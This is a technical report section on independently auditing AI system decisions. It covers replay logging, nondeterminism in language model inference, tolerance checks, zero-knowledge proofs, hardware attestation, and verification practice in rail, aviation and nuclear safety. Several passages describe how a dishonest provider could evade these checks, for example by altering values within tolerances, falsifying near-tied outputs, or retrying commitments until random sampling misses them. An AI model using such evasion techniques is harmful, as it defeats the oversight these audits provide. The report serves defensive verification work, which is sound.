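Exact arithmetic in the checker removes rounding errors from the check but not from the deployed program. To solve the problem, the issuer has to change that program or prove something stronger.

| Remedy | Why it works | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers | Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number grows too large to store | The issuer deploys a different model, which may be less accurate and needs a different kind of verifier |
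| An error margin | The issuer proves a stricter limit than necessary, and the rounding error fits in the gap | Someone has to prove a bound on the error, which may be too loose to be useful for a deep network |
| A fixed order of operations | The verifier can follow the machine's exact steps | The program runs more slowly, and a change of hardware or software may require a new proof |
| A proof about the program's code | The proof covers the arithmetic that the code specifies | Current tools struggle with large networks |

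For a small controller, a margin is probably the simplest remedy, if the requirement allows one. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic an interesting alternative because its rounding errors have known bounds.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes proofs about the code, which usually treat the network as a C program. One reason to work at that level is that the ONNX format omits many implementation details, including the order of operations. Some software also chooses between algorithms while it runs, or merges layers to save time. An auditor who has only the ONNX file therefore can't tell which calculation the machine performs.

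### What to record for a replay

An auditor can replay a decision from the running example with only the program and two numbers, but replaying an AI agent's decision requires a much fuller record.

| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The complete input, including standing instructions and earlier messages | The user's last message is only part of what the model reads |
| Retrieved documents and the results of any tools, exactly as the model received them | The originals may have changed since |
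| Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration | The issuer may have updated any of them |
| The sampling settings and the random seed | They determine which of several likely words the system chooses |
| The numerical precision, software versions, type of processor and number of processors sharing the model | They affect rounding |

Retrieved documents are easy to leave out of the log. Suppose a hospital's agent looks up a prescription before permitting a dose, and a doctor amends the prescription the next day. If the auditor's replay queries the database again, it may refuse the dose, even though the original system worked as designed. A link to the record is not enough, and a hash alone would only show that the text had changed. The log has to include the text itself, or a hash backed by an archived copy.

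The auditor should also give the model the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the tools again. Otherwise, replaying an order for supplies could place a second order.

A successful replay shows that the system produces the recorded output from the recorded inputs, but not that the output was right. If the agent had read another patient's prescription, it would read the same one in the replay and permit the same wrong dose. A replay also can't show that the recorded inputs are genuine.

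### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token. Most serving software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The seed determines the noise, so the same seed ought to give the same text. Setting the *temperature* to zero removes the noise, but *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and still produced 80 different outputs.

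The main cause is that servers process many users' requests together, in a *batch*. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the GPU may split the sum between two of its units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four, it may assign each request to a single unit, which computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. The answer therefore depends on how busy the service was, which an ordinary log of one request doesn't record.

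These differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched for all 512 tokens. After one token differed, the rest usually diverged almost immediately, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the output is a single word such as "permit" or "refuse", one different token reverses the decision.

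### Making a language model repeatable

The established solution is to use *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but they are slow. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74%.

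Both groups propose methods with less overhead. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token differs, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't require repeatable answers can skip the check.

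CoRun, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary routines, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The outputs were identical in every repeatability test.

Zhao and colleagues' method guarantees identical outputs only on the same type of hardware, with the same software, numerical format and number of processors sharing the model. An auditor working years later may need hardware that is no longer sold. The issuer must also already be using such a method when the system makes the decision, because nobody can reconstruct the original batches from a log that omits them.

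### Checking outputs within a tolerance

If the issuer used ordinary routines, the auditor can test whether the differences are small enough for rounding to explain. Karvonen and colleagues do this one token at a time:

1. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the whole logged output. The copy can process them in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the text again.
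2. At each position, the auditor adds the noise from the recorded seed and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
3. If the logged token is different, the auditor measures how far its total falls below that of the copy's choice.

Suppose the logged decision is "refuse", but the trusted copy gives "permit" a total of 7.31 and "refuse" 7.30. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 would suggest different weights, different settings or an altered log.

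In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had used the correct configuration. With about 300 tokens of output, the method could detect that a provider had secretly reduced the weights to 4 bits. Its detection score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Detecting a smaller change, in which the model's working memory was stored less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

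The method was less reliable when the auditor had to allow for several types of GPU. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard test then couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored much of the method's accuracy.

This test is therefore better suited to auditing a service than a single decision. A one-word answer provides too little evidence to rule out a slightly different model, and an issuer could falsify a nearly tied decision without creating a suspicious gap. For a single decision, the auditor should report the size of the gap as well as whether the token matched.

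Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that compares condensed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But it doesn't check how the system chose the tokens, so a provider could write any text and run the correct model on it to produce a valid record.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) apply a tolerance to each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication. They calculate a worst-case error from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and measure the actual errors on four types of GPU. For language models and similar networks, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case. If a challenger's result differs by too much, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation until they find one operation on which they disagree. A check against the worst-case error or a committee vote then settles the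 dispute.

Yao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest provider that alters intermediate values while staying within the tolerances. With the worst-case tolerances, up to 2.4% of the attacks on the model Qwen3-8B succeeded. With the measured tolerances, none succeeded, and the system flagged no honest runs. Normal operation took 0.3% longer.

These results are encouraging, but the limits were measured, not proved. A new type of GPU might round differently enough to make an honest provider fail. The tests used single precision, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' reference configuration used a 16-bit format, which has larger rounding errors. Measured limits also can't support a range verdict, because an untested input could produce a larger error.

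### Proving an output without revealing the weights

All these replay methods require a copy of the weights, which a company may refuse to hand over. It can instead publish a *commitment*, a short value that binds the company to one set of weights without revealing them, and then supply a cryptographic proof that the committed model turns the logged input into the logged output. The auditor can check the proof without the weights. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond that claim.

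Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model, although this overhead has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Sable* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describe newer systems.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Does it hide the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
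| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion | Roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Not yet |
| Lim and Yong's system | Llama-2-70B, with 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | No |

The figure for Sable is its published proving time per parameter and token, multiplied by the size of the model. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. The paper also cites FlashProve, which does hide the weights and proved outputs of a much larger model with a similar proving time for each parameter the model uses on a given token.

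Proving takes much longer without a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, on 32 processor threads, proving 16 tokens took about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, both tiny by current standards. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated another published test on a model with 0.27 billion parameters and proved 57 tokens a minute, 11% below the originally reported rate.

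The auditor also has to check which calculation the proof covers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that the earlier systems use exact integer arithmetic, so someone first has to convert the model to fixed-point form. Lim and Yong found that a converted model and the original had the same most likely next token in only about 85% of cases. If the company's service runs the original, a proof about the converted model doesn't establish that the service produced the logged answer, so the company would have to deploy the converted model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, but they haven't yet built or measured such a system.

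Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only some parts of the calculation. Their system first commits to the values that pass between all 163 parts of the 70-billion-parameter model. It then proves the first and last parts, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of selecting it is 3 in 161, or about 2%. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. This sampling may deter a provider that cheats routinely, but passing one audit is weak evidence that a single decision was computed correctly.

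The random choice also has to come from outside the company, after the company has committed to its values. Otherwise, the company could keep trying new false values until the random choice missed them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Lim and Yong ran their tests with cryptographic parameters they generated themselves, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs. A real service would need parameters from a trusted public procedure.

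The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also samples the calculation. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. However, its proofs are about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and they include the weights used in the sampled part of the calculation.

Even a complete proof of execution covers only one output. To prove "the output never exceeds this limit" for secret weights, the company would need a certificate that hides them too. An ordinary solver certificate is unsuitable because the auditor needs the query to check it, and the query contains the weights.

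### Attestation by the hardware

*Hardware attestation* takes much less computation. A processor with a *trusted execution environment* isolates a program from the machine's owner and computes a hash of the program when it starts. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the rebuilt program. Altered software can't simply report the original program's hash, because it doesn't have the key to sign it.

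*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs need a trusted environment on the main processor to do this, and that the two encrypt the data passing between them. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA addressed both weaknesses in the next generation.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running language models in confidential mode on the newer B200 GPU reduced tokens per second by about 1–3% with well-chosen settings and by 30–40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be welcome. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the H200 the relative slowdown was large for short inputs and small batches, and shrank as inputs and batches grew. A system that handles short requests one at a time may therefore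 slow down more than the B200 figures suggest.

Attestation requires the auditor to also trust the manufacturer's chip design, low-level code and keys. Yao and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the hardware's security. But for a large model whose owner won't release the weights, attestation may be the only practical evidence about every decision. It only identifies the program that ran, so the auditor still has to establish that this program records its inputs and outputs correctly.

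### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Processors occasionally give a wrong result without reporting an error. In 2021 Google engineers wrote that they had found a few cores with this fault per several thousand machines. The same year, Facebook engineers described a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Errors like these can affect a decision even if the program, the proof and the compiler are correct.

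Attestation doesn't detect the fault, because the right program is running. Repeating the calculation on the same core may give the same wrong answer, so the auditor should replay decisions on a different machine. That will expose a large error, but a small one may fall within the tolerance for rounding. A full cryptographic proof is more sensitive, because if one intermediate value is wrong, the equations no longer hold and an honest company can't produce a valid proof. A sampled proof detects the error only if the sample includes the affected part.

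If a replay disagrees with the log, the auditor should repeat it on several machines. If those machines agree with each other but not with the log, the original processor may have failed, or the log may be incomplete or altered. For a fixed rule evaluated on authenticated facts, the mismatch shows that the logged verdict is wrong, whatever the cause. For a language model, the auditor should report "not reproduced" and ask to test the original machine.

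## Independent re-verification in rail, aviation and nuclear practice

Much of the evidence so far comes from research prototypes and tests that researchers designed themselves. Rail, aviation and nuclear assessors have carried out parts of the same audit on finished software whose failure could kill people, often code that another company had written.

### Rail: proving properties of a supplier's code

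RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, turned to formal proof after tests missed dangerous faults in SACEM, its first computerised train protection system, built for the suburban line RER A. Engineers had finished validating the software when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that software experts then applied formal proof to the finished program by hand. According to *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019), the experts found more than ten unsafe scenarios in about 60,000 lines of code, and RATP had these corrected before the system entered service in 1989.

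One of those experts, Jean-Raymond Abrial, invented the B method, which RATP later required for the train protection software of the driverless Line 14. An engineer using B first writes an abstract description of what the program must do, then refines it in stages until it is detailed enough to become code. At each stage the tools generate *proof obligations*, statements that must be true for the new version to conform to the previous one. Line 14 opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin wrote eighteen years later that its software had never needed modification.

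B adds the assumption that any proof rules added by engineers are true. Engineers can add these rules when the automatic prover gets stuck, and a plausible rule may be false. For example, the rule "if a ≤ b and c ≤ d, then a − c ≤ b − d" gives 1 ≤ 0 when a = b = d = 1 and c = 0. A false rule can do as much damage as a false axiom in Lean, so the auditor should list all the added rules and ask for a proof of each.

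RATP couldn't go on requiring B, because only two signalling suppliers used it and European procurement law requires fair competition. For a time its tenders asked for B or another method with equivalent proving power, but Blanc and Ordioni report that RATP had to remove even this clause. RATP therefore needed a way to prove properties of software that suppliers had developed by other methods. At first it gave two suppliers a proof tool to use on their own programs. From 2010 RATP's assessors did the proofs themselves, with a method called PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model").

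### How PERF works

PERF starts from the finished software, so it doesn't depend on how the supplier developed or tested it. The assessors build the query themselves, which makes PERF a re-derivation rather than a re-run. The toolkit supports these steps:

1. A translator turns the supplier's source code, or the design model from which the supplier generated that code, into HLL, a language for describing systems that work in repeated cycles.
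2. The assessors write the safety properties in HLL, along with their assumptions about the environment.
3. A second translator, from another company, produces its own HLL model, and the tools try to prove that the two models are equivalent.
4. Another program rewrites the model in terms of individual bits. A solver checks it for basic faults, such as numbers too large to store, and then tries to prove each safety property.
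5. A checker reads the log of the solver's proof.

Blanc and Ordioni name the tools for steps 3 and 5 without describing them in detail. Mebsout and Tinelli use the same kind of equivalence proof in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, and report that Prover Technology and Systerel, which both make proof engines for HLL, had already used it in their tools. The proof exposes an error if only one translator makes it, but not if both do.

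The solver uses induction because a train control system runs indefinitely, so its cycles can't be examined one by one. Blanc and Ordioni illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 in each cycle and returns to 0 after reaching 10. To prove that the counter never exceeds 10, the solver shows that this is true at the start, and that if it is true in one cycle, it is true in the next. The second part holds because a counter at 10 returns to 0, and adding 1 to any lower value gives at most 10.

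Induction can fail on a true property. Suppose the counter goes up by 2 instead, and the property is that it never equals 7. The property holds because the counter only takes even values. But the solver checks every value that satisfies the property, including 5, which the counter never reaches. From 5 the counter would go to 7, so the solver reports the property as *indeterminate*. An engineer then has to add a lemma that the solver can prove and use, such as "the counter is always even". Until someone finds a suitable lemma, an auditor would have to report the verdict as "not reproduced".

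### RATP's results

Bonvoisin, who headed a safety and reliability division at RATP, reports that every time RATP used PERF, it revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed. RATP found them early enough to have them fixed before the systems entered service. The first use of PERF on a project costs about as much as conventional assessment, mostly because RATP has to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working, but assessing later changes is much cheaper. He also reports that replacing validation tests with proofs of the finished software's properties reduced the total validation workload by roughly 25%.

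RATP is reporting on its own method, and it was also encouraging other organisations to use formal proof. Bonvoisin gives no count of the bugs and doesn't explain how RATP measured the workload. "Every time" may cover few cases, since he names only two metro lines and some work for outside clients up to 2016. Another round of ordinary testing might have found some of the same bugs. Even so, his claim about bugs is easier to believe than the 25% workload figure. Engineers can check a counterexample against the supplier's software, and a supplier has good reason to dispute a false one. Nobody outside RATP can check the workload figure without its records.

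PERF also doesn't cover all the software RATP buys. The C and Ada translators accept only part of each language, and RATP customised them for automatically generated code. Blanc and Ordioni say the translators are not easy to use on handwritten code, and Line 13 has about 80,000 lines of handwritten C. RATP assesses such code by conventional methods, including manual review.

*B-PERFect* describes an extension of PERF to programs that suppliers developed with B. The extension translates B into HLL, which gives RATP a second proof of software that the supplier has already proved. The second proof is useful because it wouldn't rely on any rules that the supplier's engineers had added to the B prover.

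### Assumptions about trains and tracks

In a research project that Blanc and Ordioni describe, RATP tried to prove properties of the software that keeps track of where trains are. One property was that every train in the controlled zone appears in the software's records. The software receives only messages from trains and signals from the track, so the researchers also had to describe how real trains behave. That description took 1,640 lines of HLL, compared with 2,805 for the software's functions and 945 for the track.

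The proof relied on a description of the trains in which they never go backwards and none is short enough to fit into a gap in the track's detection system. An auditor would have to check whether both assumptions hold on the line in question. The proof would not cover a train that rolled back on a slope, however carefully the assessors had translated the software.

The project's first attempts at proof exposed translation errors and typing mistakes in the model. The researchers also added some constraints on the inputs. Such constraints can be legitimate, because some combinations of messages are impossible, but each one is another assumption for the auditor to check. In 2019 the researchers were still analysing counterexamples, so the project is evidence only of what RATP hoped to prove.

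### Configuration data

The same control software can run on several metro lines, with data files that describe each line's tracks and equipment. An error in these files can be as dangerous as a bug in the program. RATP therefore checks them separately, using a tool called OVADO on Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

OVADO reads the original data, which may be in spreadsheets or text files, and the binary data that the equipment will use. It checks that the data satisfy a list of safety rules and that the binary version is a correct conversion of the original, so nobody has to trust the supplier's conversion tool. RATP designed OVADO to work with different suppliers' systems because it had found the separate tools it wrote for earlier projects very difficult to maintain.

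In the research project, RATP also tried to prove properties for many track layouts at once. The researchers wrote constraints that any permitted layout must satisfy, for example that no switch belongs to two sections of track. They checked these constraints against real data from Lines 1 and 5, then used them in the proofs in place of a particular layout. The constraints were far shorter than a full layout, which took 150,000 lines of HLL for just one of Line 5's five zone controllers.

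An AI issuer could divide the work in the same way. Suppose the offset in the running example were a setting, c, so that h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − c). Raising c can only lower the output, so the issuer could prove once that y ≤ 1 whenever c is at least 1. After each change of settings, the auditor would only have to check that the installed value is at least 1.

### Aviation: when a tool needs qualification

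DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance on software for civil aircraft. Certification authorities accept it as one way to comply with airworthiness regulations. A developer must supply evidence that the software implements its requirements and does nothing else. The guidance lists 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure would be catastrophic.

Developers use many tools to meet these objectives, and a faulty tool can undermine the evidence that the objectives have been met. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) explains that a tool needs *qualification* if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is a demonstration that people can rely on the tool for a particular purpose. The standard's companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence required, which depends on the harm the tool could do.

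| What the tool does | Example | Qualification level for Level A software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | A code generator | TQL-1 |
| Checks the software, and its answer also justifies leaving out some other safeguard or check | A solver whose proof of "y ≤ 1" lets developers remove a limiter on the output | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, so it could miss an error | A solver whose proof replaces a manual review of the same limit | TQL-5 |

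At tool qualification levels (TQL) 1 to 4, a tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. TQL-5 is much less demanding. The user specifies what the tool must do and supplies test cases showing that it does. Nobody has to examine how the developers built the tool.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, is less strict than researchers who build proof tools often expect. It requires the underlying method to be sound, which is usually shown with peer-reviewed papers, but leaves the soundness of the program that implements it to the qualification process. A program can apply a sound method incorrectly, as Marabou did in the 2023 neural network competition, and a modest set of tests may not reveal the error.

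Cofer argues against raising the standard, because stricter rules would discourage developers from using tools that find real defects. This is reasonable when the alternative is manual review, since reviewers also miss errors. It is less persuasive for an outside audit of an AI system. The issuer chooses the solver and benefits if the solver misses a violation, so the auditor needs better evidence than the issuer's own test cases.

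Developers can also avoid qualifying a tool at a demanding level by verifying its output. For example, they can use a separate program to check a code generator's output against the design, which is a form of translation validation. Then only the checking program needs qualification, at TQL-5, rather than the generator at TQL-1. Cofer also considers running two independent model checkers and comparing their answers, but thinks at least one would probably still need qualification.

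### The Kind 2 project

Developers face a similar choice with solvers. They can qualify the solver or only a checker for its certificates. NASA funded a study of both options from 2014 to 2016, with encouragement from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Rockwell Collins led the work, and researchers at the University of Iowa contributed. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports on the project, which studied Kind 2, a *model checker*. A model checker searches for ways a system could violate a property and tries to prove that there are none.

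NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports two case studies. One produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself, and the other tested whether a small qualified checker could take its place. The report calls the exercise a simulated qualification, so it doesn't show that a regulator would accept either package for a real aircraft.

Mebsout and Tinelli, who both worked on the project, explain what the certificates contain. When Kind 2 proves a property, it outputs a statement φ and a number k. For the counter that goes up by 2 and never equals 7, φ could be "the counter is even" with k = 1. Someone who doesn't trust Kind 2 then has to confirm that:

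- φ is true in the first k cycles
- if φ is true in k consecutive cycles, it is true in the next one
- φ implies the original property

A larger k can replace a lemma. If the counter can't hold negative numbers, φ could be the original property, "the counter is not 7", with k = 4. The counter would have to pass through 1, 3 and 5 to reach 7, and no permitted value leads to 1, so it can't be at 7 after four steps from any starting value. None of its first four values (0, 2, 4 and 6) is 7 either, which completes the proof.

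Kind 2 often collects more facts than a proof needs, so it simplifies the certificate before issuing it. In one case this removed 236 of 243 auxiliary statements. An SMT solver, CVC4, then confirms the three conditions and writes a detailed proof of each, which a separate program checks. This checker has about 5,300 lines of C++, plus 444 lines of proof rules. By comparison, *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* puts the major SMT solvers at 100,000 to 250,000 lines.

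The certificate concerns Kind 2's internal translation of the design, so Mebsout and Tinelli also check that translation. They give the same design to JKind, a model checker that a different team wrote in a different programming language. Kind 2 then tries to prove that, for the same inputs, its translation and JKind's always agree on whether the property holds. This proof has its own certificate. The auditor still has to assume that the two translators don't share a defect, although JKind's developers took some inspiration from an earlier version of Kind.

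Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on designs that Kind 2 could verify within five minutes. They produced and checked a full proof of the property for about 80% of these, and a proof that also covered the translation for about 60%. The whole process generally took less than ten times as long as the original verification. Most failures occurred because CVC4 couldn't yet produce proofs for all of its reasoning.

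Some of the proofs that passed may also have had gaps. Where CVC4 couldn't justify a step, it could insert a rule called trust_f, which derives any formula, like "sorry" in Lean. An auditor would have to search each proof for this rule. Mebsout and Tinelli described the use of trust_f as a temporary limitation.

### Qualifying the solver or the checker

Most of the effort of qualifying a model checker recurs with each version, because a change to the tool may require new evidence. If developers use certificates instead, they can change the model checker freely, but they have to generate and check a certificate for every result.

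*Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* calls the traditional qualification of SMT solvers infeasible because of their size, complexity and remaining bugs. Yet the NASA project produced a qualification package for all of Kind 2, which relies on such solvers. The required level helps reconcile the two positions, because a TQL-5 package consists mainly of a description of the tool's purpose and tests of its behaviour. Producing such a package for a large tool is feasible, but it is weak evidence that the tool never misses a violation.

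Certificates therefore save a developer less paperwork at TQL-5, where the requirements are already light, than they should at TQL-4, where the developer would otherwise need evidence about how the whole tool was built. An AI auditor has a different reason to prefer certificates, because they let the auditor check the answer under audit, while qualification tests cover other problems.

Another obstacle, according to Cofer, is that proof researchers and certification authorities expect different documents. A researcher would offer a soundness theorem, while DO-330 calls for requirements, tests and records of how people use the tool. An AI issuer's proof may be excellent and still satisfy no item on a regulator's list.

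### Nuclear: comparing source code with memory chips

The main protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, England, uses software to shut down the reactor when conditions reach safety limits. During construction, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of this software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The operator therefore had a strong reason to give assessors whatever evidence they needed.

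Nuclear Electric's engineers had to consider errors in the tools that turned the source code into the binary program. The processor ran that program from PROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes a highly automated method for showing that the chips' contents were equivalent to the source code.

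This is also translation validation, but it starts from the chips instead of the compiler's output file, so it can expose errors in copying the program onto the chips as well as compiler errors.

A successful comparison does not show that the source code is correct. Members of a professional society's group on safety-critical software raised this point after meeting Nuclear Electric. Their letter, reported in The Independent, said there were gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. They also called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The group's acting chairman, Brian Wichmann, accepted that Nuclear Electric had done a good job but objected to the amount of software.

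Sizewell B backed up this program with a secondary protection system of a different design that was not computer-based, as Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. A software error that disabled the primary system would therefore not disable the secondary one. AI developers can do the same where a simple physical or electronic limit is available. In the running example, a separate circuit could hold the output at 1 even if the audit had missed a fault.

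British regulators still expect outside checks of protection software. For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, the nuclear regulator ONR distinguished the developer's own good practice from "independent confidence building", which included statistical testing, code analysis and compiler validation. The engineering company Atkins is to assess the protection software at Hinkley Point C, where two of these reactors are under construction. Power Technology reports that this assessment is mandatory before anyone loads fuel.

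Atkins planned to verify Hinkley Point C's protection software with MALPAS, a program for analysing and proving properties of code. Assessors had also used MALPAS at Sizewell B and at the Temelín plant in the Czech Republic. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the proof would be the largest yet completed with the program. Atkins has exclusive rights to use MALPAS, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the result independently would need Atkins's cooperation, a different tool, or certificates that another checker could read.

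### What carries over to AI systems

Experience from these industries applies most directly to the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the rules that determine whether an agent may act. The network differs from a train controller in several ways that affect the cost of an audit.

| | Safety-critical software | Systems built on neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 100,000 lines at Sizewell B, and 190,000 to 515,000 lines for each of five RATP programs written in B | The verified Imandra checker was tested on networks of 32 and 137 units, while large language models have billions of weights |
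| Requirements | Usually physical limits that change little, such as keeping trains apart | Often broad, and sometimes without any agreed formal statement |
| Updates | None to Line 14's protection software between 1998 and 2016, by RATP's account | Frequent, including new weights, instructions and retrieved documents |
| Assessors' access | Source code, configuration data and sometimes the installed chips | Often only the service that customers use |

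Neural networks differ from conventional software in structure as well as size. In conventional software, a line of code belongs to a function with a stated purpose, so assessors can often prove properties of one function at a time. DO-178C relies on this structure when it requires developers to trace source code to detailed requirements. Nobody can trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement in the same way.

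Aviation organisations are preparing separate guidance for machine learning. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on a standard in 2019. The European regulator, EASA, published a second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and opened a consultation on more formal guidance in November 2025. These documents address matters that DO-178C doesn't, such as whether the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Good evidence about data can make a system more trustworthy, but a verdict about every input in a range still needs a proof.

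Frequent updates weaken the economic case for proof. RATP saves money on later versions because most of the program stays the same and its assessors can reuse their properties and models. But retraining a neural network usually changes almost all the weights. The specification may carry over, but the multipliers in an old certificate generally won't fit the new network, so the issuer has to search for a new proof. A set of rules that checks the network's actions, and the proof of those rules, can stay the same when the network changes. An issuer who expects to update a model every few months would do better to put the most important limits in those rules, where the property allows it.

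Access depends on who has power over the supplier. RATP, as the customer, can make source code a condition of purchase. Blanc and Ordioni distinguish the legally required assessment from the one RATP carries out under its own safety policy, for which it has a laboratory of about 25 people. At Sizewell B, the inspectorate could withhold permission to operate. In aviation, the applicant can't get approval without supplying evidence that convinces the certification authority.

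The EU AI Act gives assessors less access. For most uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. An independent assessor, called a *notified body*, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as certain medical devices.

Under the text adopted in 2024, a notified body examines the technical documentation and can have full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can also ask for more tests or run its own. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess compliance, has found all other reasonable means insufficient, and makes a reasoned request. Government authorities that supervise products on the market can demand source code under similar conditions.

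This order suits an assessor who relies mainly on documents and tests, but someone re-deriving a range verdict needs the weights first, to build the query. A notified body could argue that no other means can establish such a verdict. But the Act doesn't require providers to issue range verdicts, so a provider could reply that tests are enough to show compliance. Customers who want a reproducible verdict will therefore usually have to obtain access by contract. RATP's old tender clause is a useful model because it specified the strength of the evidence and let suppliers choose the method. In the same way, an AI customer could require the weights, the specification and certificates that an independent checker accepts, with a new set for each update.
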